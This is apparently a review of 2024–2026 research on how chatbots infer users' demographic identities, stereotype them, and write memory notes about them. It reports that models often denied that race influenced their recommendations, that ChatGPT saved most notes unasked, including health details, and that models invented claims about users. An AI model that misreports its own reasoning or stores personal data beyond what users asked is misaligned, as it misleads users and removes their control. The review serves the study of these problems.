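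The same method failed for users who had not stated an identity. Steering towards "no information" generally made indirect answers mention the stereotyped group more often. The greetings may again be the reason, since a direction learned from "Hi" and "Good morning" does not necessarily represent uncertainty about the user's identity. The method worked where the developer already knew the right answer, but a chatbot would more often need it for users who have said nothing about their group.

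### From activations to film recommendations

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To connect activations with answers, Yan, Wu and Le compared pairs of conversations in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026). GPT-4o wrote 50 scenarios, each in several versions. One version contained cues to a group, such as a mention of a Kwanzaa celebration or a question about playground games, and a matching version had neutral remarks in the same places. Both ended with a request for five films. The cues covered nine groups by race, gender and age. The study tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including two from the Qwen3 family, which is newer than the models in the 2025 experiment.

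The researchers measured the change in recommendations by how much the plots of the recommended films differed in meaning, and by the share of films that GPT-4o labelled as associated with the group. A human annotator agreed with about 80% of the labels checked. Cues that the user was Black or a child significantly changed the recommendations of all five models, while cues that the user was White changed none of them.

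To measure the internal change, they subtracted the activations for the neutral conversation from those for the cued one:

$$\Delta A = A(\text{cued}) - A(\text{neutral})$$

They did this at the layers where the cue most influenced the output. The larger the difference between the two sets of activations, the more the recommendations tended to change, with correlations of up to 0.87. The correlation was weak for cues that had little effect on the recommended films.

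Real users give several cues at once, so Yan and colleagues also combined cues in pairs, such as race and age. Inside the model, the change from two cues looked roughly like a blend of the changes from each. But the recommendations shifted 28% to 38% less than the sum of the two separate shifts.

They then tried to remove a cue's influence in three of the models. They averaged the activation differences for one kind of cue to get a direction $v$, and subtracted the part of the activations that lay along it:

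$$h' = h - \alpha (v \cdot h) v$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this deletes that part exactly. The largest effects came at $\alpha = 5$, which reverses that part and makes it four times as large, so they reflect more than removal. At that strength, the share of race-associated films in Qwen3-8B's recommendations fell by up to 13 percentage points, and accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by no more than 2.8 points in any model. An instruction to ignore demographics had a much smaller effect, and with Mistral 7B it sometimes made the recommendations more stereotyped.

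Removing one cue without disturbing the other was less reliable. The targeted content fell significantly in seven of 18 attempts, and content linked to the other cue stayed the same in only three of those seven. A developer might want this precision to remove a racial stereotype, for example, while keeping recommendations suitable for a child.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the model is guessing the user's identity or just continuing the topic. Someone who has just mentioned Kwanzaa may get films about Black families because the model associates those films with the festival, without representing the user's race at all. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that the model infers an identity first. The request for a kimchi recipe raises the same problem.

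### Universities and neighborhoods

Models also advise people on where to study and live, which matters more than which film to watch. In *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024), Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues generated about 120,000 requests for university and neighborhood recommendations and sent them to seven chatbot models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Some requests stated the user's race ("keep in mind, I am Black"). Others used features of a dialect or mentioned something associated with a racial group, such as an organization the user volunteered for. The rest gave no cue. The researchers then looked up what share of the people in each recommended place belonged to the user's racial group.

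Stating a race changed the models' recommendations the most. Mentioning interests or organizations associated with a race had a smaller but consistent effect, and dialect had hardly any. White users, however, got about the same recommendations whether or not they revealed their race. Without any cue, models already gave recommendations similar to those they gave White users, so leaving race out of a request did not make the answer equally suitable for everyone.

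When the researchers asked whether race had influenced the recommendations, the models often denied it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended neighborhoods that were 12.5% Black on average when the request contained no cue to race. For Black users, the average was 37% when the model acknowledged an influence and 17% when it denied one. The model therefore admitted the influence in the most obvious cases, but its denials were not reliable. A language model produces an explanation of its answer in the same way as any other text, so a user cannot check for stereotyping just by asking.

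Models also explained their recommendations differently, emphasizing science and technology programs for users who said they were Asian and agricultural programs for those who said they were Black. These explanations assume more about the user than the recommendations do, because a person's race doesn't indicate what they want to study.

Kantharuban and colleagues want models to adapt to a user's identity when the user wants it and to disclose when they have done so, though they concede that it is often hard to tell what the user wants. A Black student may mention their race because they want to hear about historically Black universities, and an answer that leaves these out would serve them badly. But a student who mentions volunteering for an organization has not asked for that, and people of any race can volunteer there. Adapting to race carries a further danger in housing recommendations,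 because American cities have a long history of denying minority residents homes and services outside certain areas.

### Political views

Users' opinions can also suggest a wider identity. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) tested ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, with two sets of four opinions on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programs. One set matched the typical views of Republican voters in the United States and the other those of Democratic voters, but neither named a party. They either entered the opinions as custom instructions or got ChatGPT to save them to memory. They then asked eight questions in new chats, including how to improve America and what the world's biggest problems are.

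Answers for the Republican profile referred more to the economy and local communities, and those for the Democratic profile more to democracy and global concerns. Asked how to improve America, ChatGPT with the Republican profile proposed completing physical barriers at the border, although neither profile included an opinion on immigration. It had apparently inferred the user's other political views from four opinions, but many people who oppose gun control disagree with their party about something else.

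This small study used three accounts and collected only one answer to most questions under each condition. ChatGPT's answers vary between attempts, and its choice of news stories changed widely from day to day even for the same profile. The greatest overlap in vocabulary was between answers for the Democratic instructions and answers with no profile. Like the default recommendations that resembled those for White users, this overlap suggests that an answer without personalization can still suit some users better than others.

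As in Jin and colleagues' flat-earth example, the user had stated every opinion openly, and the stereotype came from what the chatbot added to those opinions.

### Different cues for the same group

Most of these experiments use one or two kinds of cue to indicate a user's group. In January 2026, two teams tested whether the choice of cue matters. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. They signalled that the user was Black or White, and male or female, through a first name, a stated label or an earlier chat by someone from that group. For race, they also rewrote requests in African American English. They chose questions whose correct answer does not depend on race or gender.

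For each request, the researchers measured how far a cue to the user's race, such as a name or an earlier chat, moved the answer from the one the model gave without a cue. The kind of cue mattered more than the race it indicated. The effects of different cues for the same racial group had a correlation of only about 0.66, while the effects of the same kind of cue for Black and White users had a correlation of about 0.98. If the model were responding only to race, different cues for the same group should have had much the same effect.

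Even the direction of the difference between groups depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least one cue led the model to favor Black users and another led it to favor White users, by margins unlikely to be due to chance. An audit using a single cue would have found a different direction of bias from most of the other cues in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender. There may be no single effect of race for the cues to measure, so the majority result is not necessarily correct.

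Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, compared six cues across seven models, using about 10.5 million responses. They correlated the answers given under different cues and found correlations of 0.91 to 0.96, much higher than those of Tonneau and colleagues, who correlated the changes that the cues caused. If a symptom is serious enough, a model will tell everyone to see a doctor, and this agreement raises the correlation between answers even when the cues affect the less obvious cases differently.

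The number of differences between groups depended strongly on the cue. Weeber and colleagues made 24 comparisons for each one, covering age, gender and race on eight tasks:

| How the model learned about the user | Comparisons with a significant difference between groups |
|---|---|
| Name in the system prompt (the developer's instructions) | 1 of 24 |
| Earlier chat written by a person | 9 of 24 |
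| Identity stated by the user | 20 of 24 |

A researcher who used only names could report that the models treat groups almost equally, while one who used only stated identities could report bias nearly everywhere. Only two of the nine differences found with human chats exactly matched those from another cue. Claims of bias therefore need to specify the cue. One experiment can support the claim that a model gives lower salary advice when the user has a name common among Black Americans. The broader claim that it gives Black users lower salary advice needs evidence from several cues, including the ones real users give.

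One reason for the disagreement is that models often fail to connect a cue with the intended group. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify the user's race, it recognized a stated Black identity 99% of the time. It identified the user as Black about 10% of the time from African American English and less than 2% of the time from an earlier chat. Cues also change the input in other ways. An earlier chat makes it longer and more complex, and the complexity of the language predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and task. OLMo never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet its answers changed more with dialect than the other two models' answers did. The wording of a request can evidently lead to unequal treatment even when the model doesn't guess who wrote it.

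### Evidence from real users

Weeber and colleagues regard chats written by people as the cue closest to ordinary use, because every message after the first follows earlier conversation. Users seldom state their demographic group. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) examined 1.24 million messages that people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan had sent to ChatGPT. About a third contained personal information, but only 1.5% of those messages gave the user's age and 0.3% their gender. Details about work, education, habits and moods were much more common. Chats written by language models are not a safe substitute, because the chats Weeber and colleagues took from Jiang and colleagues' PersonaMem-v2 dataset moved models' answers especially far from the ones they gave without any cue.

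Group membership seems to have smaller effects in real conversations than the scripted experiments suggest. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) added questions about salaries, benefits, medicine, law and politics to the end of conversations from two large collections, whose participants had reported their demographic details. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the gap between the highest and lowest groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883, but individual conversations could change the recommendation by as much as $20,000.

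The researchers also asked Kimi K2.6, a large open model from 2026, to guess seven attributes of each user from a single conversation. It beat the strategy of always guessing the most common group on only two of them, gender and English proficiency. On gender it scored 59 out of 100, compared with 50 for that strategy. Step-by-step reasoning might have improved its guesses, but the researchers had switched it off. Probes in two smaller models also did only moderately well.

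The topic of the earlier conversation best predicted the advice. Users who had discussed luxury travel tended to get higher salary recommendations, while those who had discussed budgets or job hunting tended to get lower ones. For Gemma 3 12B, salary figures differed by an average of $1,483 between two users from the same group who had discussed the same topic. The average difference was $25 larger when the users came from different groups but had discussed the same topic, and $194 larger when they came from the same group but had discussed different topics.

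Preventing a model from guessing users' ages would not make its advice fair. Younger users talk about job hunting more often, so they receive slightly lower salary recommendations on average, even if the model has no idea how old they are. Talking about job hunting is evidence about the user, but it has no bearing on what a job should pay. Telling the models not to base their advice on the user's characteristics helped only with the political questions.

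A chatbot with memory can draw on much more than a single conversation. Zaman and Garimella took the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people and removed messages in which users declared their age, gender, religion, ethnicity or family role. They then asked Llama 3.3 70B to infer each person's country, gender and age band from the rest. They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of the model's guesses that were right with the share of each group's members it found. A perfect score is 1. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always guessing the most common group.

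For at least half of the people whose gender or country the model guessed correctly, its answer was stable after the first 5% of their messages. That is still dozens of messages, since people averaged around a thousand each. Country may have been easier to guess than the score suggests, because the filter did not target remarks about places or money, and many Brazilians wrote in Portuguese. The model was asked to make these guesses, so the result does not show how often a chatbot makes them while helping with a task such as writing an email.

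The model correctly identified 89% of the men but only 50% of the women, and it recognized none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. It also missed almost half of the Pakistani users, often placing them in the United States or Britain. In the explanations that the researchers examined, the model repeatedly treated technical questions as a sign of a man or a Westerner, fluent English as a sign of an American, and contemporary interests as a sign of youth. Some of these associations might improve guesses about the people whose writing dominates the model's training data. But they reflect the wrong base rates for a Pakistani woman who writes software, and more messages about software would only make the wrong guess look better supported.

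Tonneau and colleagues wrote their stated labels as memory notes, in the style of "User is a Black male". GPT-5.2 almost always recognized the user's race from these notes, but almost never from an earlier chat. If a system saves an uncertain guess as such a note, the guess could therefore affect later answers more than the chats it came from.

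## What is written into memory, and how much of it the user said

ChatGPT users can download both their chats and the notes in its memory, so researchers can check how often the chatbot saves guesses as facts. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the records of 80 regular users, mostly from Europe and the United States. They had requested their data under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and donated it for research. ChatGPT had written 2,050 notes about 65 of them, an average of about 32 per person.

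### Notes from real chats

The researchers searched the user's message before each note for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget" to see whether the user had prompted it. Only 84 messages, or 4%, contained such a request, so ChatGPT had apparently written the other 96% of the notes without being asked. A word search misses unusual phrasings, but *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), a larger study, got nearly the same result with a search that also caught misspellings. It examined 7,051 notes about 766 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and found that ChatGPT had saved 95% of the notes without a request.

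Users may not know about notes they never asked for, but such notes can still be faithful to the evidence. For example, a chatbot might save "Prefers mild food" from the email about the farewell lunch.

About 28% of the notes that Dash and colleagues studied contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, such as names and details of the user's economic or social identity. About 7% contained data that the GDPR specially protects, most often about health, although OpenAI had said in its documentation that it had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive details unless asked. These shares are approximate because GPT-4o assigned the labels, and its labels matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time in a sample of 100 notes.

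The researchers also classed 52% of the notes as psychological, a finding covered in press articles such as Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026). The category is broader than that headline suggests, since it covers mental states of every kind. Of the psychological notes, 73% recorded desires, which include ordinary preferences and goals. "Prefers mild food" would count as psychological. A note that a user compares their hair to a basket of bananas would also count, because the researchers included figurative language. Emotions, such as loneliness, appeared in 14% of the psychological notes, or about 7% of all notes.

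### Two measures of grounding

According to the study's summary, 84% of the memories are directly grounded in what the user said. The 84% is the average share of a memory's words that also appeared in the user's text. The average was 47% when each memory was compared only with the message that triggered it, 63% with the conversation up to that point, and 70% when earlier memories from the same conversation were added. It reached 84% only with the user's full history, including memories from other conversations.

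Word overlap is a weak test of whether the user's words support a note. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." Only one of the note's three words, "Nirvana", appears in the request if "like" and "likes" count as different words. But if the history also contains an earlier note, such as "User likes jazz", all three words appear in the history, even though the user hasn't said they like Nirvana. They probably do, but they might be choosing a present for a friend.

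The study also used GPT-4o as an LLM judge (a language model that grades the output of other models) to rate how well each user's full history supported each note. This is a better test than word overlap. Each example in the table shows the message that prompted the note, followed by the note.

| Rating | Share of notes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stated or paraphrased | 77% | Asks for help preparing for a job interview; "is preparing for a job interview" |
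| Logically inferred | 14% | Asks for cheap meals that give more energy; wants to improve his energy by adjusting his diet |
| Weakly supported | 5% | Asks for bands like Nirvana; likes Nirvana |
| Unsupported | 4% | Asks for a cover letter and uploads a file; the user's name |

Two researchers checked a sample of 50 notes and agreed with the judge about 94% of the time. The judge found weak support or none for 9% of the notes, about three per user. Some of these notes were probably correct. In the cover letter example, the name may well have been in the uploaded file, which the judge could not see.

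One of the weakly supported notes suggests that a chatbot's own words can enter its memory. A user asked ChatGPT to change somebody's occupation to something more interesting, apparently for fiction. ChatGPT then saved that this person was now a creative director for a sustainable fashion brand. The request did not mention fashion, so ChatGPT may have suggested that detail itself.

A well-supported note can also mislead. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT turned questions about passing symptoms into lasting traits, for example by recording that a user "experiences a persistent dry cough". The note may have been accurate when it was written, but a model that reads it months later has no indication that the cough is over.

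Both studies cover the separate notes that ChatGPT used before its current summaries. OpenAI designed the summaries to stay up to date, so a mention of a cough may now disappear from memory sooner. But a summary that merges many chats is harder to check than a note triggered by a single message.

### Three remarks and a dating profile

Even if every note restates the user's words, the chatbot can add claims about the user that the available evidence does not support when it uses the notes in an answer. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) measured this kind of over-inference in *The Personalization Mirage*.

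Their benchmark, MirageBench, contains 150 fictional personas. Each has a profile of 15 attributes, such as occupation, hobbies, diet and living situation, but the model receives only three remarks by the persona. For example, Alex Chen mentions working as a software engineer at a startup in Seattle, going rock climbing last weekend and finding it amazing, and having a cat called Pixel that knocked over the morning coffee. The researchers wrote eight of the personas by hand, took 70 from Jiang and colleagues' PersonaMem-v2, and had a language model generate the rest.

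Twelve models each performed six tasks for every persona. They wrote a dating profile and a letter of recommendation, planned a weekend in an unfamiliar city, chose a birthday gift for $100, described the user's home, and said what stressed the user most. An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.7, extracted 143,616 claims about the users, about 13 per answer, and sorted them into four classes. Grounded claims restate what the user said, and reasonable claims add one common-sense inference. Stereotype claims rely on what people associate with a demographic group or an occupation. Fabricated claims have no basis in the evidence.

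Suppose a model wrote this dating profile for Alex: "Seattle software engineer who loves rock climbing. Devoted to my cat, a bit introverted, and looking for someone who shares my passion for adventure." It contains five claims:

| Claim about Alex | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is a software engineer in Seattle | Grounded | Alex said so |
| Loves rock climbing | Grounded | Alex called it amazing |
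| Is devoted to the cat | Reasonable | Alex mentions Pixel by name |
| Is a bit introverted | Stereotype | People often assume this of engineers |
| Wants a partner who shares a passion for adventure | Fabricated | Alex said nothing about partners |

The profile is invented, but Sun and colleagues give almost the same claims about climbing and a partner as examples of their classes. They define the over-inference rate as the share of claims in the two unsupported classes:

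$$\text{over-inference rate}=\frac{\text{stereotype}+\text{fabricated}}{\text{all claims}}=\frac{1+1}{5}=40\%$$

Alex's full profile describes an introvert, but the claim still counts as a stereotype because nothing in the three remarks supports it. Like Thomson's jury, the model would be right only by luck. The rate therefore measures how often a model's claims lack evidence, not how often they are wrong.

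### Invention and stereotyping

On average, 41.6% of a model's claims were over-inferences. Rates ranged from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Larger models did not always do better. DeepSeek's V4 Pro had a slightly higher rate than its smaller V4 Flash.

The task made more difference than the model:

| Task | Over-inference rate | Fabricated | Stereotype | Reasonable | Grounded |
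|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday gift | 27.0% | 18.3% | 8.8% | 32.9% | 40.0% |
| Dating profile | 28.5% | 24.0% | 4.5% | 37.5% | 34.0% |
| Weekend itinerary | 38.7% | 28.5% | 10.2% | 35.3% | 26.0% |
| Main source of stress | 39.8% | 30.7% | 9.1% | 38.2% | 22.0% |
| Letter of recommendation | 48.2% | 40.4% | 7.8% | 39.8% | 12.0% |
| Describe the user's home | 57.8% | 38.0% | 19.8% | 27.2% | 15.0% |

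A model can base a gift suggestion on a stated hobby, such as a chalk bag for a climber. Alex's remarks don't mention their home, so a model has to guess, perhaps inferring that a software engineer lives somewhere modern and functional. Letters of recommendation had the most fabrication because they usually praise achievements. A model might write that the user mentored junior colleagues when the user had mentioned only a hobby and a pet.

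Across the models, fabricated claims made up 31.1% of the total and stereotypes 10.5%. In their principle, Jiang and colleagues warn specifically against stereotypes, but these models more often invented details not recognizably associated with any group, such as a few plants in the user's apartment. Removing every stereotype would still leave about three quarters of the over-inferences.

The researchers divided the personas into three groups of 50. Stereotypical personas fit common expectations of their occupation or demographic group, counter-stereotypical ones defy them, and neutral ones do neither. The over-inference rate was 44.8% for stereotypical personas, 43.9% for neutral ones and 37.0% for counter-stereotypical ones. All 12 models had a lower rate for the counter-stereotypical group than for the stereotypical one. Stereotype claims accounted for about 5 of the 8 percentage points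 separating the two groups.

The models never saw the profiles, so they could not have known directly which personas defied expectations. The difference probably comes from the remarks. Derek Park, a kindergarten teacher, mentions knitting a scarf for his girlfriend and lifting 500 pounds. This evidence may make a model less likely to rely on stereotypes of teachers or weightlifters. The judge did see the profiles, which it used to check accuracy separately, and Sun and colleagues cannot fully rule out that the profiles influenced its borderline decisions.

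The models made fewer unsupported claims about the counter-stereotypical personas, but a claim based on a stereotype is more likely to be false when the person does not fit it. The lower rate therefore does not necessarily mean that the models served these personas better.

### Testing the 42%

The result depends on the labels of one judge model, which the researchers compared with those of one human annotator. The annotator classified 400 claims, 100 from each class, without seeing the model's labels. The two agreed on the exact class for 90% of the claims, and on whether a claim was an over-inference for 95%.

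When they disagreed about over-inference, the judge was usually more lenient. The annotator rejected 14 of the 100 claims that the judge had called reasonable, and accepted 6 of the 100 that it had called stereotypes. They agreed that all the other claims were on the same side of the line. Applying these corrections to the average shares of the four classes raises the over-inference rate:

$$0.14\times 32.5\%+0.94\times 10.5\%+31.1\%\approx 45.5\%$$

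The judge's leniency therefore does not explain the high rate. But another annotator might use a different threshold, and the researchers have not yet repeated the test with a second judge. The lack of a second judge matters most for comparisons between models, because the judge comes from the same company as Claude Opus 4.6, which had the second-lowest rate.

A more serious problem is that the scoring does not treat the user's request as evidence. If someone asks for a weekend itinerary, the judge counts the claim that they are planning a weekend trip as fabricated. The same happens with the claim that someone who asks for a dating profile is looking for a partner, though presumably they are. The annotator followed the same rule, so the high agreement between annotator and judge does not show that the rule is sensible. Sun and colleagues accept that the rates for such tasks are upper bounds.

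The instructions to be "specific and personalized" and to make the letter of recommendation convincing also encouraged invention. A user who asks a chatbot to describe what it thinks their apartment looks like is inviting a guess, and is unlikely to mistake the answer for knowledge. The 57.8% for homes is therefore a poor guide to ordinary requests, and the 27.0% for gifts is probably a better one. The letter is more worrying than the apartment description despite its lower rate, because an employer might believe the invented achievements.

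Each persona makes exactly three remarks. This is about as much as a chatbot knows about a user early on, but the benchmark does not measure how the rate changes as the chatbot learns more.

### When models audit themselves

Models seem to be more careful when explicitly asked to make inferences than when writing a dating profile. When the researchers asked them to list what they could infer from the three remarks, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences incorrect. This figure is not directly comparable with the over-inference rate, since an unsupported claim may be correct.

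A developer might therefore ask a model to check its answers before saving anything from them, but a model's check can differ widely from a judge's. Sun and colleagues had each model sort the claims in its own answers into the same four classes. Qwen3-8B had the lowest over-inference rate by its own classification, 13.0%, but the highest by the judge's. Kimi K2.5's rate was 58.2% by its own classification and 43.1% by the judge's.

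Across the 12 models, those that reported lower rates of unsupported claims tended to receive higher rates from the judge, with a rank correlation of −0.60. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so there may be no such relationship. Either way, developers should not choose a model because it reports the fewest unsupported claims, since it may be applying a more lenient standard to itself.

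Self-audits are more useful for comparing answers from the same model. When the judge scores one answer above that model's median over-inference rate and another below it, Qwen3.6-Plus's audits rank the two correctly 83% of the time, but Qwen3-8B's do so only 58% of the time, where chance is 50%. A developer could use audits by the models that are better at this ranking to find the answers that most need checking.

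### Inferences that accumulate

Unsupported claims do more lasting harm if they stay in memory. In a small pilot, each model had a structured memory with fields for preferences, personality, demographics and predictions. Two personas sent eight more messages, and the model updated its memory after each one.

GPT-5.5 had an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first message and 125 after the eighth. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 15.5 to 104.5. For nine of the 12 models, the number rose at a nearly constant rate. GPT-5.4 nano ended with 15, about as many as it started with, because it replaced about 82% of its entries each time.

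This growth is partly due to the instructions, which allowed the models to remove an earlier entry only if the new message directly contradicted it. The eight messages also gave the models more to infer from. The totals are rough because there were only two personas, and the differences between models are more informative.

The instructions allowed the models to delete contradicted entries, so they do not fully explain the results. After the second message, GPT-5.5 recorded that one persona had an "urban professional lifestyle". In the seventh message, this persona described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. GPT-5.5 kept the entry, and the researchers found no case of any model withdrawing an inference because a later message contradicted it. They recommend labelling stored claims by source.

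### Why the two results are compatible

The 84% from real ChatGPT notes is an average word overlap, not the share of memories that are true, so it can't be compared directly with MirageBench's 41.6%, which is the share of claims that Claude Opus 4.7 rated as over-inferences. A better comparison is with the 9% of ChatGPT notes that GPT-4o rated as weakly supported or unsupported, though the gap is still large.

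*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) uses "memory" only for fragments of what a user has typed, and "inference" for conclusions the user did not state. Most ChatGPT notes are close to memory in this narrow sense, while MirageBench requires answers that depend on many inferences.

ChatGPT could also draw on months of conversation, whereas the models in MirageBench had three remarks. The judge compared each ChatGPT note with the user's full history. ChatGPT could write nothing when a chat revealed nothing worth saving, but a model asked to describe an apartment had to supply details.

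Both findings could apply to the same chatbot. It might save three accurate notes about Alex and later use them to write a dating profile with several invented claims. Its memory would stay accurate unless it also saved claims from the profile, as ChatGPT may have done with the creative director. This risk is greatest when a user accepts such an answer without comment, because a later memory update could treat their silence as agreement.

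### Finding the right facts in real dialogue

The study of ChatGPT notes shows how well the chats supported what the system saved, but not what it missed. *AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested both on 2,500 real conversations from WildChat, a large collection of chats between people and language models. DeepSeek-V3.2 drafted a list of facts and preferences for each user, human annotators verified it, and other models then tried to produce the same list from the conversation.

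The researchers scored each model with F1, which combines precision, the share of the model's entries that match the list, and recall, the share of the list that the model finds. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored highest at 0.674, just ahead of GPT-5.2 at 0.672. This lead means little because DeepSeek-V3.2 also drafted the lists and judged the matches. The human annotators' lists agreed with each other at only 0.763, so even people differ considerably about what is worth recording. The judge's decisions on this task matched those of both annotators 73% of the time.

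Models made different trade-offs between the two kinds of error. Qwen3-Max had a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.62. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found more of the list, with a recall of 0.84, but saved more entries that did not belong on it.

Weaker models had particular trouble with facts that users reveal in passing. In a separate breakdown, GPT-4.1 mini recovered 55% of the directly stated facts but only 0.3% of the indirect ones, while DeepSeek-V3.2 recovered 54% and 47%. A chatbot based on the weaker model might remember "I'm vegetarian" but miss the mention of the mildest dish in the lunch email. It would then have no evidence about the user's spice preference to weigh against a group stereotype.

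Xiao and colleagues tested several specialized memory systems, all running on GPT-4.1 mini, which tended to save too much. EverMemOS found 93% of the listed facts, but only 5% of its entries matched one. At those rates, a user with ten listed facts would have about nine of them saved, among nearly 180 other entries. Mem0 found 69% of the facts, and 45% of its entries matched one. An unmatched entry may be a duplicate or a true detail that the annotators considered unimportant, so these figures don't contradict the much lower share of unsupported notes in ChatGPT.

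*HaluMem* (2025), a benchmark that tests extraction, updating and question answering separately, also reports that memory systems have persistent problems with accuracy and coverage. Updating was somewhat easier than extraction for the models in AlpsBench, where GPT-5.2 had the best score, 0.78.

Role-play caused further errors. If a middle-aged professional once played a student in a story, a chatbot should leave that out of their résumé. GPT-4.1 mini handled such cases correctly only 26% of the time, and using a memory system lowered that to 22% at best. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 84% with the conversation in view. A note such as "is a student" can omit the context that would show the claim was fictional, so Xiao and colleagues recommend that memory systems check the reliability and context of what they save.

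### Prejudice in the user's own words

A memory that accurately records a conversation can also carry stereotypes into later answers, because users sometimes express them. In *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated users who asked 100 academic questions, with prejudiced remarks in up to 30% of them. Some remarks blamed a group for a personal setback, some expressed patronizing concern, and others presented a stereotype as a statistical fact. The questions themselves were legitimate, and the system saved each exchange.

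Every 20 questions, the researchers tested the model on hypothetical decisions, such as estimating a worker's salary or a borrower's reliability on a scale from 0 to 100. Their 3,776 scenarios varied only the person's group and left qualifications unchanged. They measured unfairness by how far the groups' average scores spread around the overall mean:

$$\text{GBV}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(s_k-\bar{s})^2}$$

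Here $K$ is the number of groups, $s_k$ is the average score for group $k$, and $\bar{s}$ is the mean of those averages. If three groups score 70, 70 and 64, the mean is 68 and the spread is about 2.8. The spread is zero when every group has the same average score.

With the highest rate of prejudiced remarks, the average spread changed as follows over 80 questions:

| Memory system | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Haiku 3 |
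|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | +5.65 | +0.72 |
| LangMem | +2.31 | +2.43 |
| Letta | +1.72 | +0.23 |

An increase of 5.65 would put two groups that began level about 11 points apart. The effect depended on the combination of model and memory system. Claude Haiku 3 changed little with Mem0 or Letta, but with LangMem it changed more than DeepSeek did. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and the small Llama 3.2 3B remained fairly stable. Ma and colleagues attribute the Llama model's stability to its limited ability to adapt to context.

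When the prejudiced remarks concerned only one characteristic, such as income, unfairness also increased in 70% of the comparisons involving a different one, such as race, whereas random variation alone would produce increases in about half. Remarks about age were an exception and often reduced the other biases, possibly because they focused the model on efficiency.

The researchers added these remarks deliberately, and few real users would make such remarks in three out of ten questions. The decisions were also about people other than the user, so the experiment does not show that memory makes a chatbot stereotype its own user. It does show a limit of recording only what the user said, because a note such as "The user thinks older workers are slow" may be accurate about the user but is poor evidence about an older job applicant.

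Ma and colleagues had a separate model label any prejudice in remembered passages before the main model used them. Labels from DeepSeek-V3.1 cut the increase in unfairness by 43% to 55%. Labels from Llama 3.2 3B were unreliable, and in three of the six combinations unfairness grew slightly more than it had without labels.

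## The PersonaMem-v2 test of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical preferences

A chatbot can have in its memory good evidence of a user's taste and still answer according to a stereotype. Jiang and colleagues built PersonaMem-v2 partly to find out how often this happens. They gave simulated users both stereotypical and anti-stereotypical preferences, hid these preferences in ordinary requests for help, and tested whether models could later tailor answers to them. The models did worst on anti-stereotypical preferences, but the benchmark's design allows more than one explanation.

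### From persona to preference

PersonaMem-v2 has 1,000 simulated users. GPT-5 created each user's profile by expanding a random entry from PersonaHub, a large collection of synthetic personas, to cover topics such as work, education, relationships, values and health. It then wrote stereotypical, anti-stereotypical and neutral preferences for every user, along with others related to health or therapy, for a total of more than 20,000 preferences.

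To check whether a preference was correctly labelled stereotypical or anti-stereotypical, the researchers showed the model only the preference and had it infer who was most likely to hold it. They then compared this guess with the actual persona. A close match supported the label "stereotypical", and an opposite guess supported "anti-stereotypical".

*SubtleMemory* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark that takes its facts about users from PersonaMem-v2's profiles, gives the example of Bonita, who prefers Japanese minimalist interior design. Whether this preference is stereotypical depends on who Bonita is. If the model guessed from the preference alone that she was a young architect in Tokyo, the preference would be stereotypical for such an architect and anti-stereotypical for, say, a retired antiques dealer in Texas.

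The check infers the person from the preference, whereas a chatbot that stereotypes its user infers the preference from the person. The first inference can be usually right even when the second is usually wrong. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the population, and 20% of its members like a certain dish, compared with 0.5% of everyone else. Out of 100,000 people, 1,000 members and 475 others like the dish. Guessing that someone who likes the dish belongs to the group would be right 68% of the time, but guessing that a member of the group likes the dish would be wrong 80% of the time. "Stereotypical" in PersonaMem-v2 therefore means that GPT-5 associates the preference with that kind of person, not that most such people share it.

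### From preference to test question

GPT-5 turned each preference into a conversation of two to six turns in which the user wants help with something else, such as a translation, a social media post or a medical question. The user reveals the preference in passing, as in the line about the mildest dish. Some details are quite specific. For example, a memory model that Jiang and colleagues trained on such chats recorded that one user likes walking by a river or photographing shaded parks in spring, but avoids grassy areas because of a mild pollen allergy.

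The researchers joined each user's conversations into a history of up to 32,000 tokens. They ordered the conversations so that a user asks the chatbot to forget something only after mentioning it. Some chats contain traps, such as a message that another person wrote, a hypothetical example, or private data like a phone number. To make a longer version of 128,000 tokens, the researchers added chats about debugging code and solving maths problems, which reveal nothing about the user's preferences.

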